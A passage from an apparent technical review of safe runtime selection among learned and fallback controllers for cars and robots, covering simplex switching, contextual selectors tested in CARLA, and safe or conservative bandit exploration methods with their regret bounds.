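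The threshold rule includes no such check. In the lane-keeping tests, the context contains the distance to the car ahead but not the controlled car's own speed, so the selector cannot tell whether the fallback controller still has room to brake. An engineer could combine the two methods by letting the selector choose only among controllers whose next command is recoverable. This would require equations of motion, which the contextual approach otherwise doesn't need. Engineers would also have to repeat the work for each machine, because the switching rule has to suit the particular system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes.

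A recoverable region that holds in all conditions may also be so small that the switch takes control away too early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the region depend on the context. They study a path-following wheeled robot whose motion depends on its speed and on how sharply the path bends. Before the robot drives, they divide the ranges of these parameters into small pieces and compute a safe region for each. While the robot drives, the program assembles the region that fits the current conditions. The program can also choose among several fallback controllers, for example the one that recovers fastest.

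### Handing control back

If the fallback controller hands back control as soon as the danger has passed, the learned controller may soon cause the same danger again, and the machine switches back and forth. The usual remedy is to make the condition for handing back control stricter than the condition for taking over. The rover's fallback controller takes over when the nearest obstacle is about to come within 0.41 metres at top speed, but hands back control only at 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. Sprague and Ögren prove that a similar arrangement works with two nested regions. The fallback controller takes over when the machine leaves the larger region and keeps control until the machine reaches the smaller one.

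Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of return rule does not affect safety in their design, because the program keeps checking every command after the return. A bad rule only makes the rover slow or jerky. This argument no longer holds when a learned estimate decides when to switch to the fallback controller, as in *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023). The simulated car in that paper has a fast neural driving controller and an autopilot as its fallback. A second neural network predicts each controller's average speed and collision risk in the current conditions, and the car switches to the autopilot if the autopilot has the better combined score. To train this network, Luo and colleagues simulated 111,800 runs with each controller.

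Luo and colleagues argue that a score for the present moment is not enough to decide when to switch back from the autopilot. The autopilot is in charge because something threatened the car, and the same threat may soon recur. Weather and traffic may also change, and frequent switching can itself destabilise the car. However, the system has more time for this decision, because the autopilot keeps driving until the decision is made.

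They use this time for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For each decision, the planner simulates 500 futures over the next three road segments, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far. A decision takes 0.94 seconds on average. A car at 20 metres per second travels 19 metres in that time, so they do not use the planner for the switch to the autopilot. They also forbid switching back at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

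Luo and colleagues compared this planner with a one-way switch, which never returns control, and with a two-way switch that uses the quick score in both directions. They drove each track 30 times in CARLA, with and without a permanently blocked front camera. The table gives the number of unfinished runs on two of the four tracks.

| Track | Neural controller alone | Autopilot alone | One-way switch | Two-way, quick score | Two-way, planner |
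|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Downtown, camera blocked | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Suburb | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Suburb, camera blocked | 5 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 6 |

On the downtown track with a working camera, the planner reduced the median travel time to 152 seconds, from 251 with the one-way switch. The quick score reduced it further, to 129 seconds, but returned control to the neural controller an average of 4.5 times per run, compared with 2.4 for the planner. On the suburban track, the autopilot never finished, so the one-way switch, which left the autopilot in charge for good, never finished either. The car was better off switching back from the autopilot there, even though the autopilot was designated the safe controller.

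The selector of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues makes a new decision at every step from the current context, with no separate rule for when the fallback controller should return control. The fallback controller is therefore replaced as soon as the lowest estimate falls below the tolerance. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave contexts that include the recent past for future work.

### Selecting one controller or combining them

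Averaging works because independent errors cancel. If 15 networks' estimates of the car's position are each off by about 30 centimetres, in random directions, their average is off by only about 8. But if 14 of the networks were trained without rain and are all a metre off to the same side when it rains, the average is off by 93 centimetres, even if the other network is right. A mixture of experts avoids some of this error by adding a network, called the gate, that sets each controller's weight based on the context. The gate can come close to selecting a single controller by giving it nearly all the weight.

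The commands in any mixture can still cancel out. If one controller swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, averaging their commands sends the car straight into it. Jäger and colleagues mention such cancellation as one reason it is hard to prove a blend of controllers safe, even when one of them is verified. Selection avoids this problem by leaving a single controller in charge at any moment, although switching between controllers can also cause harm.

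The benefit of selecting a controller at run time depends on the set of controllers available. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues call a set biased if each controller works well only in certain contexts, and also ask whether the controllers together cover all contexts.

| Controllers | Together they cover all contexts | They leave gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Averaging works well, and selection has little to add | Every method does badly |
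| Biased | Selection has the most to gain | Selection helps where at least one controller is safe |

Having many controllers does not guarantee that one will work in every context, because they can all fail together. If 15 controllers each failed independently in a fifth of all contexts, the chance of all failing in a given context would be 0.2 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 100 billion, but shared weaknesses make this more likely. The 15 networks in the driving tests share one architecture and steer by images from the same kind of front camera, so a dirty lens would probably affect them all. The selector could then only pick the least bad network or call the fallback controller, which should therefore use different sensors. In the tests of Luo and colleagues, the blocked camera made the neural controller collide but did not affect the autopilot.

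Training controllers to correct one another's mistakes does not necessarily help either. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tried boosting, which trains each new controller to focus on the cases the previous ones got wrong. The first controller learned the task well, but the other 14 overfitted to the few examples it handled poorly, and the combination performed much worse than any other method they tried.

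### Results in the driving simulator

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested their selector in both of their CARLA scenarios, lane keeping and city traffic with pedestrians. The networks only steer in lane keeping, but in traffic they also set a target speed, and a collision counts as a violation. Each network learned from about 90,000 simulated images.

A small first test checked whether the selector finds the right specialist. It used four controllers, each trained for one kind of scene. The share of runs that satisfied the specification levelled off at around 80% after about 200 training runs. The selectors picked the intended controller between 50% and 100% of the time. They confused heavy rain at noon with heavy rain at sunset, but this did little harm because the two specialists performed almost equally well in both.

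The main tests used all 15 controllers and the full 1,000 training runs, followed by 500 test runs per method. The baselines were a mixture of experts and a weighted average that gave more weight to networks with smaller errors. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the specification.

| Controllers and test contexts | Lane keeping | Traffic and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, tested where at least one had trained | Averaging below 50%; selector about 30 points higher, and up to 80% with the fallback | Averaging just over 10%; selector about 30 points higher, and up to 70% with the fallback |
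| Biased, tested in all contexts | All methods below 50% without the fallback; mixture slightly ahead of the selector | All methods below 50% without the fallback; mixture level with the selector |
| Unbiased, tested in all contexts | Averaging slightly ahead of the selector without the fallback; mixture far behind | Selector ahead of both, after more training for the controllers |

The 80% and 70% figures are the best results with biased controllers, at a false-alarm rate of 30%. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report the selector's gain over averaging as "around 30%", which presumably means percentage points. In the second row, the fallback controller raised satisfaction by up to 30 points in lane keeping and 20 in traffic, also at a false-alarm rate of 30%. For the unbiased controllers in traffic, the researchers first had to retrain the networks on about 150,000 images each, because the original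 networks did poorly under every method.

As expected, selection clearly beats averaging when each controller is a specialist and every test context has a specialist that fits it, even without a fallback controller. The evidence for selection is weaker in other cases. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report that, with biased controllers tested in all contexts, their selector overtakes the mixture of experts at a false-alarm rate of only 5%. But the mixture had no fallback controller, so this comparison shows the value of having one, together with a risk estimate for deciding when to use it. It does not show that selecting is better than mixing, because an engineer could also give the mixture a risk monitor.

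The methods also learned from different data. The mixture and the average used about 450,000 labelled images, while the selector used the yes-or-no outcomes of 1,000 runs. The selector did well to keep up, but it had the advantage of learning from the same outcome that the tests measured. In lane keeping with unbiased controllers, the mixture did so badly that Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suspect overfitting or poor tuning, so a better-tuned mixture may well close some of the gaps.

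Violations stayed frequent. Even at the best setting for biased controllers, the car broke the specification in about one in five lane-keeping runs and three in ten traffic runs. With 500 test runs, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points. In the runs with violations, the selector may have chosen a bad controller, or the fallback controller may have taken over too late or failed on its own. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues do not break the violations down by cause, so it is hard to say whether better risk estimates would prevent them.

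### Data collection, model size and speed

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also tested whether choosing the most uncertain training runs helps. They trained two neural-network selectors on the same number of runs, one on random runs and the other on runs the logistic learner had chosen. In lane keeping, the two did almost equally well. In traffic, the network trained on random runs satisfied the specification more often once the required confidence approached 30%, but it did so by calling the fallback controller far more often, and its false alarms rose sharply.

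The logistic selector did better than either network when false alarms are counted. In traffic, the network trained on random data overtook it in satisfaction only at a required confidence of about 55%, where the network's false-alarm rate was around 47% and the logistic selector's was 0%. This comparison changes both the model and the data. Testing a logistic selector trained on random runs would have separated the two effects, but Luque-Cerpa and colleagues left it out as redundant. In the main tests, neural-network selectors also did worse than logistic ones with biased controllers, probably because 1,000 runs are too few for neural networks.

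Adding controllers mainly reduced false alarms. With unbiased controllers in lane keeping, going from 1 controller to 15 raised satisfaction by only 3%. That is close to the sampling error, although testing all the selectors on the same random scenes should make the comparison more reliable. False alarms at a given threshold fell considerably, which Luque-Cerpa and colleagues attribute to the selector's greater confidence in its best controller. Some of that confidence may be unfounded, since the lowest of 15 noisy estimates tends to be too low. Satisfaction did not fall, however, so any overconfidence did little harm here.

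Both selectors are fast enough to use while driving. The logistic selector only multiplies its weights by the context once and takes 4.5 microseconds per decision on average. The neural-network selector takes 205 microseconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second moves about 4 millimetres.

### From the simulator to physical machines

The fallback controller in the driving tests builds on CARLA's own lane-following behaviour, which can read the road layout and the car's exact position from the simulator. A real car has to estimate both from its sensors, perhaps in the same rain that caused the switch to the fallback. The test car also drove slowly. The sample program for lane keeping sets its speed at 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops within 2.5 metres from that speed but needs 90 metres from 30 metres per second, so a late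 switch does less harm in these tests than it would at higher speeds.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested no physical vehicle, but later work has tried parts of the idea on real machines. Jäger and colleagues used their switch on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. They report that the switch kept the system safe in simulations and hardware experiments, including after they deliberately injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between two commands. Their switch uses context, but it relies on regions computed from equations of motion and does not learn from the outcomes of earlier runs.

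Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a selector that learns on the robot itself. They trained several walking controllers, ranging from bold to cautious, for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Training for the more cautious controllers put more weight on the worst outcomes. A bandit algorithm then tried the controllers on unfamiliar terrain, added up the reward from each stretch of walking, and settled on the best one within two minutes.

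Two minutes is encouragingly fast, but the robot's task was easier than the car's. The reward mainly measured how closely the robot followed the commanded speed, and the robot had no separate safety specification or fallback controller. Zeng and Dixit's algorithm also uses no context. It assumes that each controller's rewards keep the same distribution over time, so if the robot walks from gravel onto ice, the algorithm can choose a poor controller based on results from the gravel until it has gathered enough new ones.

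## How exploration treats a controller that has hardly been tried

Zeng and Dixit's walking robot learned during use which of its three controllers was best. In seven trials on flat ground and seven on a ramp, the selector settled on the controller with the highest reward. In seven trials on grass, it ruled out one controller and kept dividing its choices between the other two, whose average rewards were similar. Any selector that learns during use needs a rule for how often to try a controller it has rarely tried before.

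A selector cannot simply use whichever controller has the best record so far, because one unlucky run could make it abandon its best controller. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give an example with two options in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and otherwise 0, so its average is higher. A learner that tries each once and then always picks the one with the better record has a one-in-four chance of getting 0 from the second option, after which it uses the first forever.

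### Random trials at a fixed rate

A simple remedy is to pick a controller at random every so often and use the one that has performed best so far the rest of the time. Computer scientists call this ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random trials. Suppose ε is 5% and one of four controllers violates the specification in 20% of runs. In 10,000 runs, the selector makes about 500 random trials. About 125 of them use the bad controller, and these cause about 25 violations. The next 10,000 runs add about 25 more, because ε stays at 5%.

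In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) criticises this rule because its exploration schedule ignores the results so far. After a thousand bad runs, the worst controller still gets a quarter of the random trials. The rule also ignores the context, so a random trial is as likely in heavy rain as in sunshine.

The versions with proven regret bounds explore less as they gain experience. Slivkins lets the exploration rate fall roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^(1/3), where *t* is the run number. If the rate were exactly 1/*t*^(1/3), 10% of runs would be random trials around run 1,000 and 1% around run 1,000,000. Over a million runs, random trials of the bad controller would cause about 750 violations, compared with 2,500 at a fixed 5% rate. But over the first 10,000 runs they would cause about 35 instead of 25, because this schedule explores more at the start.

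### Optimism

A more selective rule gives every controller the benefit of the doubt. Let the reward be 1 for a run without a violation and 0 otherwise. If controller *c* has an average reward *r̄* after *n* runs, and there are *T* runs in total, its upper confidence bound is

$$\mathrm{UCB}(c)=\bar r_c+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_c}}$$

The square root is a margin of error, and with high probability no controller's true average exceeds its bound. The selector always uses the controller with the highest bound. As Slivkins explains, a bound can be high because the controller has done well or because it has hardly run. If the controller performs badly, the extra run still shrinks its margin.

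This limits how often a bad controller can run. The proof shows that the selector picks a controller only if its true average is within twice its margin of the best controller's. A controller with a gap of Δ therefore runs at most about 8 ln *T*/Δ² times. If the bad controller violates in 20% of runs and the best in 4%, the gap is 0.16. Over a million runs, the bad controller gets at most about 4,300 runs, with 860 violations, well below the 2,500 from random trials at 5%. Over 10,000 runs, though, the limit is about 2,900 runs and 580 violations. The actual number is probably much lower, but the theorem does not show that optimism is safer than random trials early on.

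### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the selector keeps a probability distribution over each controller's risk, based on the runs so far. Before each run, it draws one value from each distribution and uses the controller with the lowest value. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) explain in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* that this leads to exploration because the distribution of a little-tried controller stays flat and so sometimes produces the lowest draw.

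Suppose controller B has had 4 violations in 100 runs, controller C has never run, and the selector starts by treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The draw for C is lower than the draw for B about 4.9% of the time, so that is C's chance of being chosen for the next run. The chance drops to 0.3% if C's first run ends in a violation and rises to 9.5% if it doesn't.

The optimistic rule, by contrast, runs C at once. With *T* = 10,000 and a true risk of 20%, it would typically use C for about 50 runs in a row, causing about 10 violations, before returning to B. Thompson sampling tries C much less, but only because its starting distribution gives an untried controller an average risk of 50%. A more favourable starting distribution will lead to more trials. The regret bound that Foster and Rakhlin prove for Thompson sampling also holds only on average over the starting distribution,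 so it guarantees little if that distribution is wrong.

### A selector for a fast and a safe controller

None of these rules uses the context. One could run a separate bandit for each context, but Foster and Rakhlin show that the regret bound then grows with the square root of the number of contexts. For the 140 lane-keeping contexts in the driving tests, that is a factor of about 12. The standard alternative, LinUCB, assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of context features, so experience in one context carries over to others. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses LinUCB to choose among learned policies based on the current state. A more flexible, nonlinear version did no better in that work.

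Gohari and colleagues apply the same idea to two outcomes, because their fast controller earns more reward while their safe one has a lower expected cost. The cost measures danger, and a robot might incur it, for example, by coming close to an obstacle. The two objectives to maximise are the reward and the negative of the cost.

The algorithm assumes that objective *i* follows a linear model,

$$y_i=\theta_i^\top\psi(z,x)+\text{noise}$$

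where ψ(*z*, *x*) is a list of features that describes the state *z* together with controller *x*. Each objective has one list of weights θ, which all controllers share. A run under one controller can therefore also provide information about another, unlike in the logistic model of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues.

After each step, the selector estimates the weights by least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It then draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate, which is the set of all θ with

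$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_i)^\top V_t(\theta-\hat\theta_i)}\le\beta_t,\qquad \beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{d\ln\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$$

Here *V* is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over all steps so far, *d* is the number of features, σ measures the noise, and *L* and *S* are upper bounds on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. For each objective, the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoid is wider in directions where the selector has less data.

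The optimistic index is the best value of the objective that any weights in the ellipsoid allow:

$$\hat\mu_i(x)=\hat\theta_i^\top\psi(z,x)+\beta_t\sqrt{\psi(z,x)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(z,x)}$$

The square root has the same form as the uncertainty *u*, which was used only to choose the next simulated test drive. Here, the square root makes a controller look better.

To choose between the controllers, the selector works out how much each could lose in any one objective:

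$$\hat\epsilon(x)=\max_i\max_{x'}\big(\hat\mu_i(x')-\hat\mu_i(x)\big)$$

The selector then uses the controller with the smallest such loss. Suppose the fast controller has an index of 0.9 for reward and −0.3 for safety, and the safe controller has 0.4 and −0.1. The fast controller's loss is 0.2, because its safety index is that much lower than the safe controller's. The safe controller's loss is 0.5, the gap between their reward indices, so the selector uses the fast controller.

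### Optimism about cost

An optimistic safety index makes a controller look safest when the selector has the least data on it. The table compares a hardly tried controller with a well-tested one.

| Controller | Estimated cost | Optimistic value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly tried | 0.05 ± 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Well tested | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The optimistic rule selects the hardly tried controller, even though its estimated cost is more than twice that of the well-tested one. Replacing the impossible −0.05 with zero would not change the order. A cautious rule, which ranks each controller by the upper end of its range, selects the well-tested one.

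The hardly tried controller may really have a cost of zero, but a cautious selector never runs it and so cannot learn this. This drawback matters only if the selector can still learn. In *Diffusion Policy with Bayesian Expert Selection for Active Multi-Target Tracking* (2026), a selector chooses among several expert policies with a reward model that stays fixed once the system is in use. Trying an expert could not improve that model, so the selector ranks the experts by the lower end of their predicted reward, and this avoids those with little data. The same reasoning favours caution for a selector trained only in a simulator.

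Chen and colleagues defend optimism about risk for selectors that do learn in use. Their algorithm counts an option as permissible until the data show that its risk exceeds a tolerance, and uses the permissible option with the highest optimistic reward. They prove that the number of times it uses an unsafe option grows only in proportion to log *T*. The leading term for an option with risk ν and tolerance α, if it earns more reward than the best safe option, is

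$$\frac{\ln T}{\nu\ln\frac{\nu}{\alpha}+(1-\nu)\ln\frac{1-\nu}{1-\alpha}}$$

With a tolerance of 2% and 10,000 runs, this comes to about 31 runs and 6 violations for a controller with a 20% risk, and about 1,160 runs and 46 violations for one with a 4% risk. Slightly unsafe controllers can cause more violations in total than very unsafe ones because it takes more runs to tell them from safe ones. The theorem also has slower-growing terms, which could add a good deal to these numbers at 10,000 runs, and it covers a problem without contexts.

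Chen and colleagues' main example is a drug trial, where a few patients may have somewhat more nausea than intended while doctors look for a dose that helps everyone. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) similarly argues that optimism brings very large gains with a "relatively mild" increase in safety violations, and that strict enforcement requires strong assumptions. This argument is persuasive where slightly exceeding a limit does little harm, but much less so for a car, where a single violation can be fatal and the number of violations matters more than their average size. Other algorithms therefore restrain exploration by limiting either the total loss or the risk of each decision.

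### Pareto regret

Gohari and colleagues prove a bound on Pareto regret, which is the sum of the chosen controllers' Pareto gaps over all steps. A controller's Pareto gap is the smallest amount that must be added to each of its expected outcomes so that no other controller Pareto dominates it. One controller Pareto dominates another if its expected outcomes are at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. *Multi-Objective Generalized Linear Bandits* (2019) traces Pareto regret to a 2013 paper by Drugan and Nowé.

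If the linear model holds, then with high probability the Pareto regret of the algorithm after *T* steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T}\,\log T$$

The average gap per step therefore shrinks to zero. In the proof, the chosen controller has at least as good an index as any rival in at least one objective, so its true shortfall in that objective is at most twice its margin of error. The margins shrink as data accumulate. With the experiments' settings of two features and a δ of 5%, this argument limits the average gap to about 0.6 after 1,000 steps and 0.02 after 3 million. The largest possible gap is 3.

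However, the chosen controller can do well in reward every time and never in safety. In an example from Gohari and colleagues, controller A has the expected outcomes (0, 1) and controller B has (2, 0). Suppose the first number is reward and the second is safety. Neither controller dominates the other, so both have a Pareto gap of zero. A selector that always uses B has no Pareto regret, although it gives up one point of safety at every step. Always using A, or choosing by coin toss, would also produce no Pareto regret.

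This case is probably common, since an engineer has little reason to keep both a fast and a safe controller unless each is better at something. Pareto regret penalises the selector only in states where one controller is worse in both respects. *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit* (Xu and Klabjan, 2022) extends the measure to outcomes that follow no fixed probabilities, but it also avoids weighing the objectives against each other, so the problem presumably remains.

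*Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017) also considers regret separately for each objective. If safety is the dominant objective, the best choice in the example is A, and a selector that always uses B builds up one point of safety regret per step.

### The largest loss in any objective

Gohari and colleagues recognise that Pareto regret cannot distinguish between A and B, so they add a second measure, the cumulative maximal loss. At each step, it adds the chosen controller's largest shortfall in any objective compared with the other controllers. A falls short by 2 in reward and B by 1 in safety, so they conclude that the algorithm must pick B.

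The algorithm prefers B, the less safe controller, because Gohari and colleagues assume that the engineer has scaled the objectives so that one unit of each matters equally. If a unit of safety is worth three units of reward, A's outcomes become (0, 3), B falls short by 3, and the algorithm picks A. The most important safety decision in this method is therefore the choice of scale, which the engineer makes before any learning begins.

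Their second theorem bounds the average maximal loss by

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\epsilon_t(x_t)+\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

The second term shrinks with experience, but the first need not. In the example, the first term stays at 1 even when the selector's estimates of all the outcomes are exact, because it loses something whichever controller it chooses. The bound is still useful because the selector already computes the first term, so an engineer could monitor it while the machine runs. An average of 0.1 would mean that, apart from the shrinking term, the selector loses at most 0.1 per step on average in either objective. The engineer could not tell from this average whether the loss was in speed or in safety.

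### Tests in Safety Gym

Gohari and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with a reward and a cost at every step. In the first task, a small robot has to reach a goal while avoiding danger zones. In the second, it also has to push a box to the goal and avoid pillars. In the third, a car has to press the right button while avoiding moving boxes.

Gohari and colleagues trained the fast controllers with ordinary reinforcement learning and the safe ones with versions that keep the average cost below a limit. The safe controllers are therefore not verified fallbacks, and they warn that the safety of the combination depends on these controllers. The context comes from the controllers' neural networks, which estimate the reward and cost of the next step. Gohari and colleagues consider these estimates accurate enough for the linear model to hold, but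 a network may well be least accurate in the unfamiliar situations where a selector most needs a warning.

Gohari and colleagues plot results for up to 3 million steps, with each data point averaged over 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. In all three tasks, the combination's average reward and average cost were lower than the fast controller's and higher than the safe controller's.

Gohari and colleagues also checked how often the selector avoided a dominated controller. At each decision, they froze the simulation and ran both controllers from the same state to compare the true outcomes, which would be impossible on a real machine. The selector chose correctly more than half the time throughout, and they conclude that it does significantly better than switching at random.

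The evidence for that conclusion is thin. If only steps with a dominated controller counted, a coin toss would be right half the time. Steps where neither controller dominates have no wrong choice, so if they counted as correct, a coin toss would score above half. Gohari and colleagues do not say how they treated these steps. One would also expect random switching to give a reward and a cost between those of the two controllers, unless the switching itself caused trouble. Gohari and colleagues did not compare their combination with a random selector, so the tests show that it is a compromise between its two controllers, but not how much of that is due to learning.

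## Limiting total loss against a baseline controller

Optimism and Thompson sampling use poor controllers less often over time, but neither limits the total loss along the way. Often the machine already has a controller that works fairly well. Its owner may accept some loss while a selector looks for a better one, as long as the loss stays within a fixed share of what the existing controller would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, formulated this requirement for a fictional company whose manager wants to test new website content but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point.

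The existing controller is the baseline controller. Let μ₀ be its average reward per round and μ(*c*) the average reward of controller *c*. The selector must satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(c_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{in every round }t$$

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the owner is willing to lose. Because the limit applies in every round, the selector cannot lose heavily in the first week and make up for it later. The difference between the two sides is the exploration budget.

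Suppose the baseline's reward is 0.9 per round and α is 0.1. The selector then has to average at least 0.81, so each baseline round adds 0.09 to the budget. A trial of a new controller might yield no reward, which would reduce the budget by 0.81, the amount that nine baseline rounds add. The first trial can therefore take place after nine baseline rounds, and *n* baseline rounds allow at most *n*/9 trials.

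### The test in each round

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, adds a check to the optimistic rule:

1. The selector picks the controller with the highest upper confidence bound as its candidate.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound for each controller, which is the observed average minus a margin of error, or zero if that is negative.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of the controllers used in all earlier rounds, plus the candidate's. The sum is a cautious estimate of the total reward if the candidate runs next.
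4. If this sum is at least (1 − α)μ₀*t*, the selector uses the candidate. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The limit holds in every round if all the confidence bounds are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm takes the baseline's average reward as given, a reasonable assumption for a controller with a long record. Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates this average, with a regret bound of the same order.

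The check can limit the use of a good controller for a long time. Suppose the new controller in the example earns 0.95 on average and δ is 5%. A selector that knew the true averages would never need the baseline. The simplest margin that Wu and colleagues give is √(2 ln(*s*³/δ)/*s*) after *s* trials. If the observed average stays at 0.95, the lower bound remains at zero for about the first 30 trials, and each of these still requires nine baseline rounds. Later trials require fewer. After about 890 baseline rounds and 750 trials, the check stops failing and the selector stays with the new controller.

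### What the limit adds to regret

With *K* new controllers, the regret of Conservative UCB after *T* rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{TKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* grows like the logarithm of *T*. The first term is the usual regret of the optimistic rule, and the second is the price of the limit. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second term ten times as large. The price is lower if the baseline is nearly as good as the best controller and the others are clearly worse, because the selector soon rules those out and loses little in the rounds it spends on the baseline.

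A simpler method is to run only the baseline until the budget covers the largest regret the optimistic rule could cause, and then explore without checks. This multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 11 in the example, instead of adding a separate term. Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has added regret of order *K*/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the owner checks the total only once, after the last round.

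### Conservative choices that depend on the context

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the check to contexts. They use the same kind of linear model and confidence ellipsoid as Gohari and colleagues. The selector again starts with the optimistic choice. It then searches the ellipsoid for the weights under which its exploratory choices, including the new one, would have earned the least in total. It uses the new choice only if

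$$\min_{\theta\in C_t}\theta^\top\Big(\psi_t+\sum_{s\in S}\psi_s\Big)+\sum_{s\notin S}b_s\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t}b_s$$

Here *C* is the ellipsoid, *S* is the set of earlier rounds in which the selector followed the optimistic choice, ψ is the features of context and controller, and *b* is the baseline's expected reward in that round's context. The second sum covers the earlier rounds in which the selector used the baseline. The baseline's expected reward can vary with context, for example 0.95 on dry roads and 0.8 on wet ones.

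In this version, the regret that the limit adds does not grow with time, because the selector falls back on the baseline in only a bounded number of rounds. But the proof allows about 90 million of these rounds when there are four features, δ is 5%, the proof's scale constants are 1, and α and the baseline reward are as in the example.

The actual number is probably far lower. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 options with four features and used the tenth-best as the baseline. The algorithm used the baseline for a long time at first, but its regret per round approached that of the unrestricted algorithm within 40,000 rounds. It never broke the limit in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unrestricted algorithm broke it in a significant share of them, especially when α was small.

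### Less caution under the same limit

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a selector that used the true averages to check the limit exactly. Its regret was almost the same as without a limit, so most of the regret that a limit adds comes from not knowing whether a trial would exceed it.

Garcelon and colleagues first improve on Conservative UCB by estimating past rewards more tightly. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each controller, as though every average were too high at once. Their method subtracts a single margin from the total reward received, because random errors partly cancel in the sum. With ten controllers used 100 times each, the separate margins add up to about three times the single one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

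The second improvement applies when the optimistic choice fails the check. In those rounds, the earlier algorithms use the baseline, so the selector learns little or nothing about the alternatives. The new algorithm instead uses the controller with the highest upper bound among those that pass the check, provided that bound is above the baseline's reward.

The regret bound keeps the same order, but the measured regret drops. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten options each, ran them for a million rounds with α at 0.05, and reported results for the problem on which their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Even there, regret fell by more than 51%. The tighter estimate alone reduced it by 43% and the wider choice alone by 12%. In a similar test with 30 options and 100 features, regret fell by 38%, almost all of it from the wider choice.

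They also studied owners who check the total only at fixed intervals. The total may then fall below the limit between checks, as long as the baseline could restore it before the next one. If the owner in the example checks every 100 rounds, the selector can make ten trials at the start, before it has saved anything. With long enough intervals, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound.

### Deploying a policy learned from logged data

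Instead of paying for trials from a budget, one can estimate how well a new policy would do before using it. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, developed the Safe Exploration Algorithm for search engines, where a policy decides how to rank documents. The algorithm starts with the baseline policy and logs each context, choice and reward, together with the probability *p* with which the policy made that choice. From this log it trains a new policy and estimates its average reward with the weighting by 1/*p* that Dudik and colleagues use to judge an untried rule. Such a calculation is called an off-policy estimate, because the data come from a different policy. The margin of error after *t* rounds is

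$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}+\frac1t\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}\sum_{i,j=1}^{t}(\hat R_i-\hat R_j)^2}$$

where *R̂* is the weighted reward of one round and *b* is the largest value it can take. The new policy takes over only when its lower confidence bound is at least as high as the upper bound of the policy in use. From then on, the log records the new policy's choices, which may include some that the old one rarely made.

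The margin shrinks slowly if the log contains rare choices. For example, suppose a selector has four controllers and picks one at random in 10% of runs. The least likely controller then has a 2.5% chance of running, so *b* is 40 for rewards between 0 and 1. With δ at 5%, the first term of the margin alone is still 0.05 after about 6,900 runs.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any one time, the algorithm avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% in their experiments. The algorithm repeats the comparison in every round, so this result does not guarantee a 90% chance of avoiding every bad deployment. The confidence bound also assumes that the policy was chosen independently of the data, but the algorithm evaluates each policy on the same log used to train it. Evaluating policies on separate test data would remove this second problem.

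The experiments used real search data with simulated clicks. In one setting, clicks closely matched the documents' relevance, while in another they were nearly random, with a 40% chance of a click on a useless document and a 60% chance on an excellent one. The table shows the average gain over the baseline during ten million rounds, on a ranking score from 0 to 1. The comparison method learns online without a safety check.

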